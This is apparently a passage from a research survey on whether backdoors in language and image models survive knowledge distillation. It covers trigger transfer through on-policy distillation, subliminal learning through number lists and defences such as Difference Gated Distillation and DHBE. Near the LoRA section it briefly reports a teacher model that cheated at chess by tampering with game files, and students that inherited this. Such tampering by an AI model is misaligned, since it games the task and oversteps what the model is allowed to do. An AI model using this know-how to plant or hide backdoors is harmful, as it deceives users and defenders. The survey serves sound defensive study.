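The experiments used four teacher-student pairs. A Llama 3.2 teacher with 3B parameters taught two students, one with 3B and one with 1B. A Qwen2.5 teacher with 7B taught a 1.5B student, and a Qwen3 teacher with 32B taught an 8B student. Each teacher had an ASR of at least 85% and an FTR of at most 10%.

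The main backdoor made the teacher answer harmful requests. When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the students' ASRs ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. When 2% did, several students' ASRs exceeded 60%, and the highest was 89.2%.

Three other backdoors passed to the students when 2% of the prompts were triggered. One made the model call positive film reviews negative, and its ASR was above 90% in all four students. Another made the model write like a pirate, with ASRs between 69% and 77%. The third made it recommend owls when asked to choose an animal.

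Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found a similar effect with teachers that still had a backdoor after safety training. The student's attack success rate reached 70% with triggered prompts making up 3% of the data.

The student doesn't have to write a harmful answer to learn the backdoor. Fu and colleagues repeated their main experiment but deleted every harmful answer before the teacher scored it, and the ASR still rose with the share of triggered prompts. The teacher's probabilities for the remaining harmless answers can still be affected by the trigger. If the student starts with a refusal and the teacher gives that refusal a low probability, training makes the student less likely to refuse the next time the trigger appears. Filtering out the student's harmful answers therefore doesn't keep it from learning the backdoor.

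### Forward KL, reverse KL and who writes the answers

Most of the distillation experiments described so far minimise forward KL, KL(p ‖ q), where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Fu and colleagues minimise reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p). Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student assigns very little probability to a token the teacher is likely to produce. Reverse KL uses the student's probability as the weight, which makes it large when the student is likely to produce a token that the teacher rarely would.

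Fu and colleagues tested whether this choice matters by comparing on-policy distillation with three methods that use fixed answers written by the teacher. The teacher and student were both Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, 2% of the prompts contained the trigger, and all four methods used the same number of prompts and updates. The last two columns are percentages.

| Method | Who writes the answers | What the student learns to match | ASR | FTR |
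|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities, with reverse KL | 89.2 | 15.8 |
| Logit distillation | Teacher | Probabilities, with forward KL | 61.7 | 8.3 |
| Training on teacher text | Teacher | Text | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher | Probabilities, with reverse KL | 53.3 | 16.7 |

On-policy distillation and offline reverse KL use the same loss and differ in whether the student writes the answers, so the 36-point gap between them comes from letting the student write. Logit distillation and offline reverse KL use the same answers and differ only in the direction of the KL divergence, which changed the ASR by 8 points. The published averages and spreads are consistent with three runs on only about 40 test requests each, so differences of this size among the three offline methods mean little. No on-policy test used forward KL, so it isn't clear whether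 writing its own answers would affect a student as much with that loss.

Training on the teacher's text is also much less safe when the data includes triggered inputs than it was in the earlier experiments. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, students trained on text picked up almost none of a backdoor that transferred strongly when students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The prompts in that study didn't contain the full trigger, so the teacher wrote ordinary answers. When a prompt does contain the full trigger, the teacher writes out the target behaviour and the student learns it from the text.

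The strong on-policy result may seem surprising, because Tang and Yang found that reverse KL failed to teach students new facts. The results may differ because of how likely the student is to show the behaviour before training. Suppose the teacher starts a compliant answer to a triggered request with probability 0.90 and refuses otherwise. The next table uses the earlier gradient formulas to show how strongly each loss pushes up the student's score for complying.

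| Student's probability of complying | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

A student that has never seen an arbitrary fact gives the right answer a probability near zero, where reverse KL has almost no effect. But a chat model already answers some harmful requests, so its probability of complying starts higher, and the effect of reverse KL grows as that probability rises.

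This doesn't explain why offline reverse KL did so much worse with the same formula. A plausible reason is that most tokens in the teacher's fixed answers come after the teacher has begun to comply, by which point the student would often continue in the same way. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead scores the student's own refusals, so training moves the student away from refusing, which is what protects against the backdoor.

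### Removing the trigger's effect on the teacher

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the student learns the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and clean prompts. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in the trigger word. For each pair, they averaged the teacher's log probabilities, rescaled the result so that the probabilities added up to 1, and trained the student to match it on both prompts.

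Suppose the teacher complies with probability 0.90 when the trigger is present and 0.02 when it isn't. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the square root of the product, which gives √(0.90 × 0.02) = 0.134 for complying and √(0.10 × 0.98) = 0.313 for refusing. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the probability of complying is 0.134 / (0.134 + 0.313) = 0.30 for both prompts. The trigger no longer affects what the student learns, although the teacher's general tendency to comply remains.

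With this change, the difference between the students' ASR and FTR fell to nearly zero in all four pairs of models. In another test, the researchers kept the differences but swapped the triggered and clean probabilities in half of the pairs. This also weakened the backdoor, and in some cases students showed the target behaviour more often without the trigger than with it. The student therefore needs a consistent link between the trigger and the change in the teacher's probabilities to learn the backdoor.

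### A defence that replaces rare words

A defender can't average the pairs in this way without knowing the trigger, so the proposed defence, Difference Gated Distillation, relies on a guess about where the trigger might be. It skips common words and replaces a rarer word in the prompt with a synonym, while a language model checks that the request still means the same thing.

The student answers the original prompt, but the teacher scores the answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the rewritten one. At each token, the program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

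s = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(r ‖ m)

Here p comes from the original prompt, r from the rewritten one, and m is their average. If s is above a threshold, the student trains on r instead of p, so its training pairs the trigger word with the teacher's normal response.

For the teacher in the example, a change from 0.02 to 0.90 gives s = 0.48. Fu and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.0025, which is low enough that a change from 0.02 to 0.05 activates the defence. Ordinary synonyms can cause changes of that size, so the defence also replaces many harmless probabilities. The table shows the effect on the Llama student with 2% triggered prompts. All results are percentages. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

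| Threshold | ASR | FTR | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 55.7 | 53.2 |
| 0.0025 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 71.3 | 59.8 |
| 0.005 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 73.1 | 61.7 |
| 0.01 | 31.7 | 5.8 | 75.0 | 62.8 |
| 0.02 | 40.0 | 9.2 | 78.1 | 64.3 |

The recommended threshold reduces the ASR from 89.2% to 15.0%, but the student scores 7 points lower on IFEval and 4 points lower on MMLU than with the highest threshold. The researchers could weigh these losses against the drop in ASR because they knew the trigger, but a real defender would see only the losses.

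ONION, an older defence that deletes words which make a sentence less fluent, left an ASR of 30.8%. But its student also answered 21.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, so the trigger added only 9 points, about the same as with Difference Gated Distillation. The Difference Gated Distillation student does better because it refuses more reliably in general. Fine-tuning the student on clean data left an ASR of 55.0% and an FTR of 31.7%.

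The defence relies on the trigger being a rare word with a harmless synonym. De Muri and colleagues' backdoors would probably get past it, because their triggers are made up of common words, which it ignores. It would also fail if the backdoor responded to a topic, since a synonym wouldn't change the topic.

Luo and colleagues propose Lazy Defense, which doesn't depend on the kind of trigger. It limits how strongly the KL term can change the student in each update. This delayed the backdoor when few prompts were triggered, but a delay helps only if the defender stops training before the backdoor appears. They also found that, in most settings, the backdoor appeared earlier when the KL divergence was calculated over several likely tokens at each position instead of only the token the student had written.

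### When the teacher is clean but the images are not

Poisoned distillation data can also give a student a backdoor that its teacher never had. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, using classifiers trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The trigger was a small white square, and the attacker wanted the student to classify images of deer with the square as frogs.

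Adding the square to photographs of deer and labelling them "frog" implants the backdoor only if the student learns from the labels, because a clean teacher still classifies a deer with a square on it as a deer. In these tests, the attack success rate was close to 100% when the student learned only from labels and nearly zero when it learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

A different kind of poisoned image removed this protection. The attacker altered photographs of deer so that the clean teacher classified them as frogs, although people still saw deer, and then added the square. The teacher's wrong answer now matched the attacker's label. With one common way of altering the images, the student classified 99% of triggered deer as frogs, whether or not it also trained on the labels. A student distilled on clean images misclassified 3% to 4% of them this way.

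The test photographs contained the square but not the other alterations, so the student had learned to respond to the square itself. Some other ways of altering the images gave much lower ASRs, down to 6%. Ma and colleagues suggest that those students learned to recognise the alteration instead of the square.

The ASR was about 75% even when the attacker replaced only 500 images, which is 10% of the deer photographs and 1% of the training set. Making the student smaller didn't help, since the ASR stayed at 99% or higher in students with 3 to 11 million weights. However, the study used only one pair of classes on CIFAR-10, and the students' clean accuracy was mostly between 70% and 82%, well below that of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in Pang and colleagues' tests.

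The results were less clear on a set of ten ImageNet classes, where the attacker wanted Chihuahuas with the square to be classified as Egyptian cats. The attack success rates were between 90% and 98%, but one student distilled on clean images already misclassified 39% of triggered Chihuahuas this way.

So even a perfect inspection of the teacher isn't enough for a defender. Ma and colleagues suggest rejecting images whose predicted class changes after a small transformation, such as a slight crop. They didn't test this filter, which might also remove difficult but harmless images.

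### Distillation without any real data

Some defenders have no suitable images at all, for instance because privacy rules protect the medical records or faces that the model was trained on. Data-free distillation replaces them with artificial inputs, which often come from a second network called a generator. The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and training sets it against the student:

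max over G, min over S of the average of d(T(G(z)), S(G(z)))

Here T and S are the outputs of the teacher and the student, and d measures how far apart they are. Training alternates between updating the generator to make images that increase d and updating the student to reduce it. The student gradually learns to match the teacher on a wide range of inputs, which should include real photographs.

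This method undermines the coverage argument. In the earlier linear example, the KL divergence between the teacher and the fresh student after training was zero on clean stop signs but about 3 on a stop sign with the yellow square. A generator optimized to find disagreement is therefore pushed toward recreating the square, even though nobody put one in the data.

*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* tested three data-free methods with ten backdoors on CIFAR-10. Each method passed on between three and eight of the backdoors with an ASR above 90%, whereas distillation on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images passed on none. One of the generator-based methods had an average ASR of 48.3%, compared with 5.5% for the clean images. Results varied greatly between triggers. A small grid in the corner had an ASR of 96.9% in the student, while the faint waves of the SIG attack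 had no effect.

The study's defence looks for suspicious images by shuffling the channels in the teacher's last layers. Shuffling usually changes the prediction for an ordinary image, but a backdoor may survive because it depends on only a few channels. The defence therefore discourages the generator from making images whose predictions stay the same after shuffling. If necessary, it also trains the student to ignore patterns that change many of its answers. The defence reduced the average ASR to 10.3% but also lowered average clean accuracy from 78.3% to 72.3%.

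Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, took a similar approach but restricted the student throughout training. They added a second generator that produces small patches. For an artificial image x and a patch r, the student's loss is

L = |T(x) − S(x)| + λ · |S(x) − S(x + r)|

The first term trains the student to match the teacher, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when the patch appears. The patch generator searches for the patch that changes the student's answer most, so the student keeps learning to ignore whichever patch currently affects it most. The defender only has to assume that the trigger is small, and doesn't need to know what it looks like or which class it targets.

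The main test used 5-by-5-pixel patches and a λ of 0.1. The table averages results for nine CIFAR-10 backdoors, made with three attacks and three trigger sizes. ASR and clean accuracy are percentages.

| Method | Clean images | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (suspect model) | – | 87.31 | 94.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 14.31 | 90.57 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2,000 | 3.60 | 90.62 |
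| DHBE | 0 | 1.59 | 94.27 |

The patch term was essential. In a separate test with many triggers, data-free distillation without it left an average attack success rate of 50% and a maximum of 98%.

Yan and colleagues also pasted the same trigger into each test image nine times. For BadNets backdoors, this raised the average ASR from 2.2% to 60.5% in models repaired by fine-tuning and from 3.6% to 62.2% in those repaired by neural attention distillation. With DHBE, it rose only from 0.05% to 1.2%. Much of the backdoor had therefore survived the other two repairs, even though a single trigger rarely activated it.

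DHBE's student starts as an exact copy of the suspect model, so the method works only if the patch term finds and removes any backdoor in the copied weights. The whole process took about six hours on one 2018 graphics card. All the tests used square patches on image classifiers, and the method has no clear way to handle triggers that change the whole image, such as WaNet's slight warp or the coarse pattern of light and dark in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

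## Can a backdoor pass through data unrelated to its trigger?

Keeping the trigger out of the distillation data may not be enough, because a student can sometimes pick up a trait from data that have no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too, although a filter for animal words would have found nothing to remove from the lists.

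A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a preference, because the student has to learn both the target behaviour and its trigger.

### What the theory guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student that takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs on any data also moves towards the teacher in general. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the core of the argument.

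Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and fine-tuning then changes the teacher's weights by Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the distillation data change by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. The student tries to reproduce this change, and its first training step is proportional to

δ = JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

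Δ · δ = ‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, and moves it towards the teacher whenever JΔ isn't zero, that is, whenever fine-tuning has changed the teacher's outputs on these data. This holds even if the data don't involve the trait.

The guarantee holds only if the student starts at or very near the teacher's starting weights and the teacher's change is small, and it covers only the student's first step. It also doesn't establish which of the teacher's changes the student will copy, or how much of them.

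Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect continues after the first training step. They used a small handwritten-digit classifier with three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students classified an average of 55.28% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

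The average training step helped only slightly with digits. The similarity between the student's steps and the direction that improves digit recognition averaged 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But it was positive on 78% of the steps, and the small improvements added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A defender can't remove a backdoor this way, because finding the part of each step that strengthens the backdoor would require triggered inputs.

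The noise images may have made transfer easier. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse the same kind of experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* and argue that noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network. They also find that transfer depends on how many extra outputs the student has to match.

### How a clean input can change the trigger's weight

The coverage argument holds only if training on clean inputs does not change the student's response to the trigger. Whether that is true depends on how freely the student's weights can change.

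The earlier linear example has one weight for an ordinary feature and one for the trigger. Suppose the attacker's fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights along a single direction, adding 0.1 to the ordinary weight and 8 to the trigger weight. The student starts from the same original model. On a clean stop sign with an ordinary feature of 1, fine-tuning raised the teacher's score by 0.1, from −3.1 to −3, and the student is trained to match the new score.

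A student that can change each weight separately adds 0.1 to the ordinary weight and leaves the trigger weight unchanged. But a student that can only move along the teacher's direction must add 8 to the trigger weight for every 0.1 it adds to the ordinary weight.

| Model | Added to ordinary weight | Added to trigger weight | P(speed limit), clean | P(speed limit), with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
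| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Teacher | 0.1 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.993 |
| Unconfined student | 0.1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Confined student, halfway | 0.05 | 4 | 0.045 | 0.721 |
| Confined student, finished | 0.1 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.993 |

Both finished students match the teacher perfectly on clean images, so they have the same distillation loss. Both also satisfy the theorem, since adding 0.1 to the ordinary weight already moves a student towards the teacher. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will transfer.

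At the start, the clean image gives a gradient of about −0.0004 along the confined student's one direction. A stop sign with the trigger would give −7.7, about 18,000 times as much, so a backdoor that passes this way should need a lot of data or training.

Zhang and Chen tried something similar with networks that classified both handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They fine-tuned the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student from the same clean starting point to match only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. In a network with four hidden neurons, the student confused the two garments 41% as often as the teacher did, on average. Wider networks of this type passed on less of the confusion, and two small convolutional networks passed on almost none. A network with only four hidden neurons probably has to use the same ones for digits and clothes, which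 makes it more like the confined student.

Fine-tuning with LoRA also restricts how a student can change. It represents the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, whose rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. LoRA restricts the number of directions but not which ones they are, so a student could in principle find a change that fits the clean data and leaves out the backdoor. The linear example is an extreme case in this respect. But a change with few directions that has to fit the teacher's answers to thousands of prompts may well resemble the teacher's own change.

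### A backdoor that passed through lists of numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred an actual backdoor this way. Their teachers answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. They made three such teachers from Qwen3.5-9B, using rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers only. The training set had 226 prompts with female names, answered in French, plus 226 with male names and 2,057 without names, all answered in English.

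Each teacher then received 200,000 prompts that contained three to nine numbers and asked for up to ten more. The researchers dropped every answer that the original model would also have given. They kept half of the remaining answers, about 90,000, choosing those that the teacher was most likely to give relative to the original model. The students started from the original Qwen model, used the same kind of LoRA as the teachers, and trained for 16 epochs to match the teacher's token probabilities. The loss included only the 29 tokens that can occur in a list of numbers, so the students couldn't learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to French words.

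The table shows the share of French answers, in per cent, averaged over the three teachers and their students.

| Prompt | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Female name from the teacher's training data | 95.5 | 23.5 |
| Other female name | 95.1 | 20.2 |
| Male name or no name | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The students learned the condition as well as the behaviour, and the backdoor worked for names that neither they nor the teacher had trained on. By the measures used for the other backdoors, their ASR averaged 23.5% and their FTR was zero. The ASR varied a lot between students, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

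The backdoor also passed through text alone, but that took far more data. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student on 4.5 million number lists written by a teacher, without using the teacher's probabilities. The student first answered a female-name prompt in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its ASR reached 17.0% and then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This teacher was built by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations instead of using LoRA, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of using text. Still, 3.4 million examples is about 65 times the size of Alpaca, and a defender who trains on a few tens of thousands of written answers probably uses far less data than the backdoor needs to pass this way.

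Several choices in the main experiment favoured transfer. It kept only the answers most typical of the suspect model, which a defender would have no reason to do, although someone who supplied a ready-made distillation set could. It also restricted LoRA to the attention layers, which Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge isn't standard practice. When they applied rank-8 LoRA to all attention and MLP layers (the other main type of layer in these models), the ASR never exceeded 1.0%. With rank 1 on all layers, it was 3.5%. They call their results an "existence proof" and don't claim to know how often such transfer happens in practice.

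Simpler traits may be less sensitive to these choices. The same researchers used a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files or state. Students trained on its number lists, with rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. This experiment used a different, larger Qwen model, so its results are only loosely comparable with those for the French backdoor.

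### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the French experiment with students of different ranks, choosing the best learning rate for each. The backdoor transferred most at ranks 3 to 8, and less both at ranks 1 and 2 and at ranks 32 and above.

The backdoor didn't transfer at any learning rate with full fine-tuning, which updates the weights directly without LoRA's limit on directions. It also didn't transfer when full fine-tuning updated only the attention weights. Yet the fully fine-tuned students matched the teacher's number lists as closely as the LoRA students did. Likewise, in the linear example, two students fit the clean data equally well, but only the confined one has the backdoor.

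Feng and colleagues suggest that the best rank depends on how complicated the trait is. When they reduced the teacher's own LoRA update to its strongest directions, one direction kept nearly all of its French answers, but it took about three to keep its full preference for French over English after a female name. A student with fewer directions might be unable to represent the whole backdoor, while one with many more can fit the numbers in other ways. However, they used only one teacher, whose update had rank 8, so the best rank may depend on the teacher's rank instead. The full fine-tuning result comes from a single seed, and transfer to the LoRA students was still increasing when training stopped.

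More data could change the result for full fine-tuning, as it did for animal preferences. In those tests, the teacher was a Qwen2.5 model instructed to love cats. After training on 25,800 of its number lists, a student with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, but a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also developed a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set was much less effective than adding new lists. The French experiment used about 90,000 lists, and Feng and colleagues don't report full fine-tuning with more.

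These results contradict the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), which found that transfer rose and then fell as rank increased. According to Feng and colleagues, that pattern appeared because every rank had the same learning rate, and low ranks need a higher one. Full fine-tuning can transfer a trait, but it seems to need much more data. Feng's group doesn't dispute the earlier paper's finding that the effect weakened or disappeared when the student's system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

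Penalising large weight changes, which a defender might try in order to limit the risk, made students more likely to pick up animal preferences. With 10,000 lists and no penalty, students with rank-128 or rank-256 LoRA hardly acquired the preference for cats. With a suitable penalty, they named the cat in 71% to 80% of answers. One common penalty, which shrinks the LoRA matrices a little at each step, left the student with a weight change that had little more than one effective direction, in effect turning a high-rank student into a low-rank one. Feng and colleagues didn't test penalties on the French backdoor.

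### Does the student need the teacher's starting weights?

Under the theorem's conditions, shared starting weights are enough to move the student towards the teacher, but the theorem doesn't show that they are necessary. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and some later researchers concluded that transfer requires models that start out alike.

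Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that traits pass from teacher to student through accidental connections in the weights, such as a link between owls and certain numbers, and that two models would share these connections only if they began almost identical. They added random noise to a model's weights and started both teacher and student from the noisy model. Animal preferences then transferred 1.9 times as strongly as without the noise in a Gemma model, and 1.3 times as strongly in a Llama model. The experiment supports the claim about accidental connections better than the claim that the models must begin almost identical, because teacher and student always started from the same noisy weights.

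In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the second part directly on Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open language models with versions that differ in their initial random weights or in the order or source of their pretraining data. They trained students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal. The next table shows the share of students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

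| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the first row meets the theorem's condition. In the second, the models had the same random weights before pretraining, but their weights had diverged by the time distillation began. Transfer in the other rows was more frequent than chance could explain, so shared starting weights aren't necessary. They do make a large difference, which the table understates because its medians leave out the students that didn't beat every control. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training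 that damaged the student's general language ability.

When students were trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for identical models, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But much of this transfer came through data related to the preference. The training text contained no animal names, yet the teacher still gave those names a higher probability at many positions, and the student copied that. When the experiment used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss almost eliminated transfer from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A backdoored teacher that behaves normally without its trigger should leak less of its target behaviour in this way, although the backdoors with triggers made of common words show that some do leak.

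Feng and colleagues found the same large gap between related and unrelated models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million number lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named it in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

Number lists are an unusual kind of distillation data, and ordinary prompts may carry traits between model families more easily. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. This may be because the teacher's answers contain faint clues to its traits. In one such dataset, whose teacher favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When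 they generated new answers and filtered them with a stricter language model, students named Catholicism about half as often.

### Choosing a student from another model family

Subliminal learning is strongest when the student and teacher start from the same weights, so the original model that the attacker fine-tuned is a riskier student than it may look. A clean model from another family avoids this problem. If its vocabulary differs from the teacher's, the defender has to train it on text the teacher generates rather than on the teacher's token probabilities, and text also seems to carry less of the backdoor.

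There is little evidence for backdoors specifically. Dubiński's and Feng's groups tested the French backdoor only on students with the same base model as the teacher. The closest test between model families used a skill, counting letters, instead of a backdoor. Training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27.3% to 59.8%. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

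Choosing a student from another model family doesn't protect it when the distillation data contain the trigger or parts of it. De Muri's group found this when their French backdoor passed from Llama to Mistral. The theorem also doesn't explain why student image models with architectures similar to the teacher's sometimes kept more of a backdoor, because those students didn't have the teacher's starting weights.

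A defender who has to use the original model as the student can update all of its weights instead of using LoRA. De Muri and colleagues did this in their Llama 2 tests, where the students picked up little or none of the existing backdoors. Full fine-tuning needs more memory than LoRA, and the results for animal preferences suggest that it protects less as the dataset grows. A larger dataset also helps the student keep the teacher's useful skills, so the defender faces a trade-off in choosing its size.

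## How can a defender tell whether the backdoor is gone?

Almost every attack success rate (ASR) quoted so far comes from a test with a known trigger. A defender can't run that test and can only collect indirect evidence, mostly by comparing models with each other.

### What a test of a known trigger can prove

Suppose a trigger works on a share p of inputs, and a defender tries it on n of them. If the tests are independent, the chance that it never works is (1 − p)ⁿ. The value of p that makes this chance 5% is the 95% upper bound:

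p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the trigger fails in all 300 tests, its true attack success rate is probably below about 1%. With 99 tests, the upper bound is 3% if the trigger never succeeds and 4.7% if it succeeds once. The defender should still compare the measured rate with a clean model's.

The bound applies only to the trigger tested. A student that ignores one rare word 300 times may still respond to another, and there are far too many candidates to try. Even a defender who knew that the trigger was three of the 1,000 most common words would have about 166 million combinations to test.

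Testing the model on ordinary prompts doesn't help much, because the trigger may be too rare to appear in them. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 300 has a 97% chance of containing none. The defender would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one. If the backdoor affects only harmful requests, the prompt with the trigger would also have to be a harmful request to reveal it.

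### Comparing the student with its teacher

If distillation has removed the backdoor, the teacher and the student should respond differently to the trigger, so inputs on which they disagree are worth inspecting.

Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, find tampered training images by comparing a backdoored classifier with a distilled copy. The user distils the classifier on clean, unlabelled images, then runs both models on the untrusted training set and compares their answers. The comparison needs a distilled model that performs as well as a clean one, which they report achieving in a companion paper, *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation* (2020).

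The method raises false alarms when an imperfect student disagrees with its teacher on clean images. It also misses triggered images when the student has inherited the backdoor, because the student then agrees with its teacher on them.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, and an attacker has tampered with 500 of them. The teacher assigns 99% of the tampered images to the target class. Teacher and student disagree on 5% of the clean images, spread evenly over the classes. The table compares a student without the backdoor to one with an ASR of 96%, about what Lee and colleagues measured for their corner pattern.

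| Student | Tampered images with disagreement | Clean images with disagreement | Disagreements where the teacher chose the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 495 | 2,475 | 743 |
| Inherited backdoor | About 20 | 2,475 | About 268 |

Only one in six of the first student's disagreements with the teacher involves a tampered image. But if the defender groups the disagreements by the teacher's answer, the target class stands out, with 743 compared with about 248 for each of the others. With the second student, the target class has only about 20 more than each of the others, so the defender would probably conclude that the data were clean.

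A defender without the training set could instead run the suspect model alongside the student after deployment, act only on the student's answers, and save the inputs on which the two models disagree. The defender would have to pay to run both models, and would find a trigger only after someone had used it.

Two language models rarely write the same sentence, so the defender needs a looser comparison, such as whether both refused, used the same language or called the same tool. A disagreement may only mean that the student has lost a skill. In the earlier insurance example, the two models would disagree on old claim codes that the student never learned, and someone would have to read those prompts to see that they were harmless. A disagreement can also come from a backdoor that is active in the student, since some backdoors stay dormant in the teacher and become active only after distillation.

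### Planting a backdoor as a test

A defender can test the procedure with a backdoor whose trigger they know. They add the backdoor to a copy of the suspect model, distil the copy as planned, and measure how much of the backdoor reaches the student. This shows whether the procedure can remove the planted backdoor, but the result's relevance to an unknown backdoor depends on how similar the two are.

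Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, looked for similarities inside language models. They used two nonsense strings, two writing styles and two sentence structures as triggers, all of which made the model answer harmful requests. For each trigger t, they measured the average change in a layer's activations h when they added the trigger to a prompt x:

change(t) = average over x of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

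They then compared the directions of these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type had similarities of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types, such as a nonsense string and a writing style, still reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The changes might be similar merely because the triggers lead to similar answers. To check this, Iwahana and colleagues looked at prompts where two triggers had produced clearly different answers, and the similarity remained high. They also tried a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets harmful answers from a model without a backdoor. It changed the activations in a less similar direction, even where the answers closely matched. These checks support a shared mechanism, but they used only 4 and 16 prompts.

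Like Huang and colleagues, the researchers used the planted backdoor to remove the unknown one. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained the planted trigger, then tested the unknown backdoor's trigger. The table shows the unknown backdoor's attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Unknown trigger | Before | Fine-tuning on refusals | Planting and removing a second backdoor |
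|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense string | 83.84 | 57.58 | 1.01 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 87.88 | 7.07 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 24.24 | 2.02 |

Results for Qwen and Mistral models were similar. Each figure comes from a single run on 99 prompts, but the differences are much larger than chance would explain. The method worked only when the planted and unknown backdoors had the same target behaviour. When the planted backdoor made the model insult its user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the planted one barely reduced the unknown one's ASR. A defender therefore has to guess the unknown backdoor's target behaviour, or plant several backdoors with different target behaviours.

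All these removals used fine-tuning. A shared mechanism in the teacher is less informative when distilling into a fresh student, because what the student learns depends largely on which inputs the distillation data covers. Two triggers can lead to the same behaviour through the same layers but differ greatly in how often they occur in that data.

The test could mislead a defender. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the same distillation procedure removed the BadNets patch but not the corner pattern. If a defender had planted the patch as a test in a teacher that already had the corner-pattern backdoor, they would probably have seen the patch disappear and approved a student that still had the corner-pattern backdoor.

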